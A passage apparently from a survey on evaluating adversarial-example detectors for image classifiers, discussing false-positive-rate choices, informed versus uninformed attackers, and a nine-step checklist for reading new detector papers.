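Most of the recent papers compared earlier follow the rule that designers should attack their own detector, but few report the results at a fixed false-positive rate. Independent testing is also rare. Carlini and colleagues estimated in 2019 that for every ten papers proposing a defense, only one re-tested earlier defenses. Tramèr noted in 2022 that detectors still lacked the strong guidelines and benchmarks that researchers had developed for robust classifiers.

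Researchers have not settled on a false-positive rate for evaluating detectors. Carlini and Wagner asked for results at 1%, but Bryniarski and colleagues and Zimmermann and colleagues used 5%, in line with many earlier papers. The choice matters less for showing that a detector fails, because an attack that succeeds at 5% also succeeds at 1%, where the detector flags fewer inputs. For a claim that a detector works, 1% is the harder and more useful test, though even that rate is too high for many systems in which attacks are rare.

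Researchers also disagree about attacks that ignore the detector. Tramèr and colleagues would move them to an appendix and keep them only to show that simple attacks don't work. Liang and colleagues considered it realistic that an attacker wouldn't know about the detector. Designers can satisfy both sides by reporting results against informed and uninformed attackers separately, as long as they don't present resistance to uninformed attackers as evidence of resistance to informed ones.

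### A protocol for reading a new detector paper

1. **Find the claim.** Write down the distance, the budget, what the attacker knows and the false-positive rate. If any of these is missing, the claim is incomplete.
2. **Find the strongest attack on the classifier and detector together.** If there is none, the paper says nothing about informed attackers, however high its detection rates are.
3. **Examine that attack.** Ask whether a better loss always means a more successful attack, whether the designers tried several weights or methods, and whether they tried to match the features of a clean image.
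4. **Look for impossible results.** Success should not fall with a larger budget or more steps, and an informed attack should do at least as well as an uninformed one. Without a budget, it should always succeed.
5. **Ask whether the attack can find a known weakness.** Good evidence would be a planted adversarial example, or success against a similar defense that others have already broken.
6. **Work out the robust accuracy with detection.** Count the strongest attack on each image, and include errors and false alarms on clean images. An AUC alone isn't enough to do this.
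7. **Compare the result with the best classifier at half the budget.** If the detector implies a much better classifier than any known, suspect the attack first.
8. **Estimate how many alarms would be real.** Use the share of attacks expected where the detector would run, and the detection rate for informed attacks.
9. **Check the data, the code and any outside tests.** Look for results on more than one kind of dataset, a trained model that still runs, and an attack by someone other than the designers.
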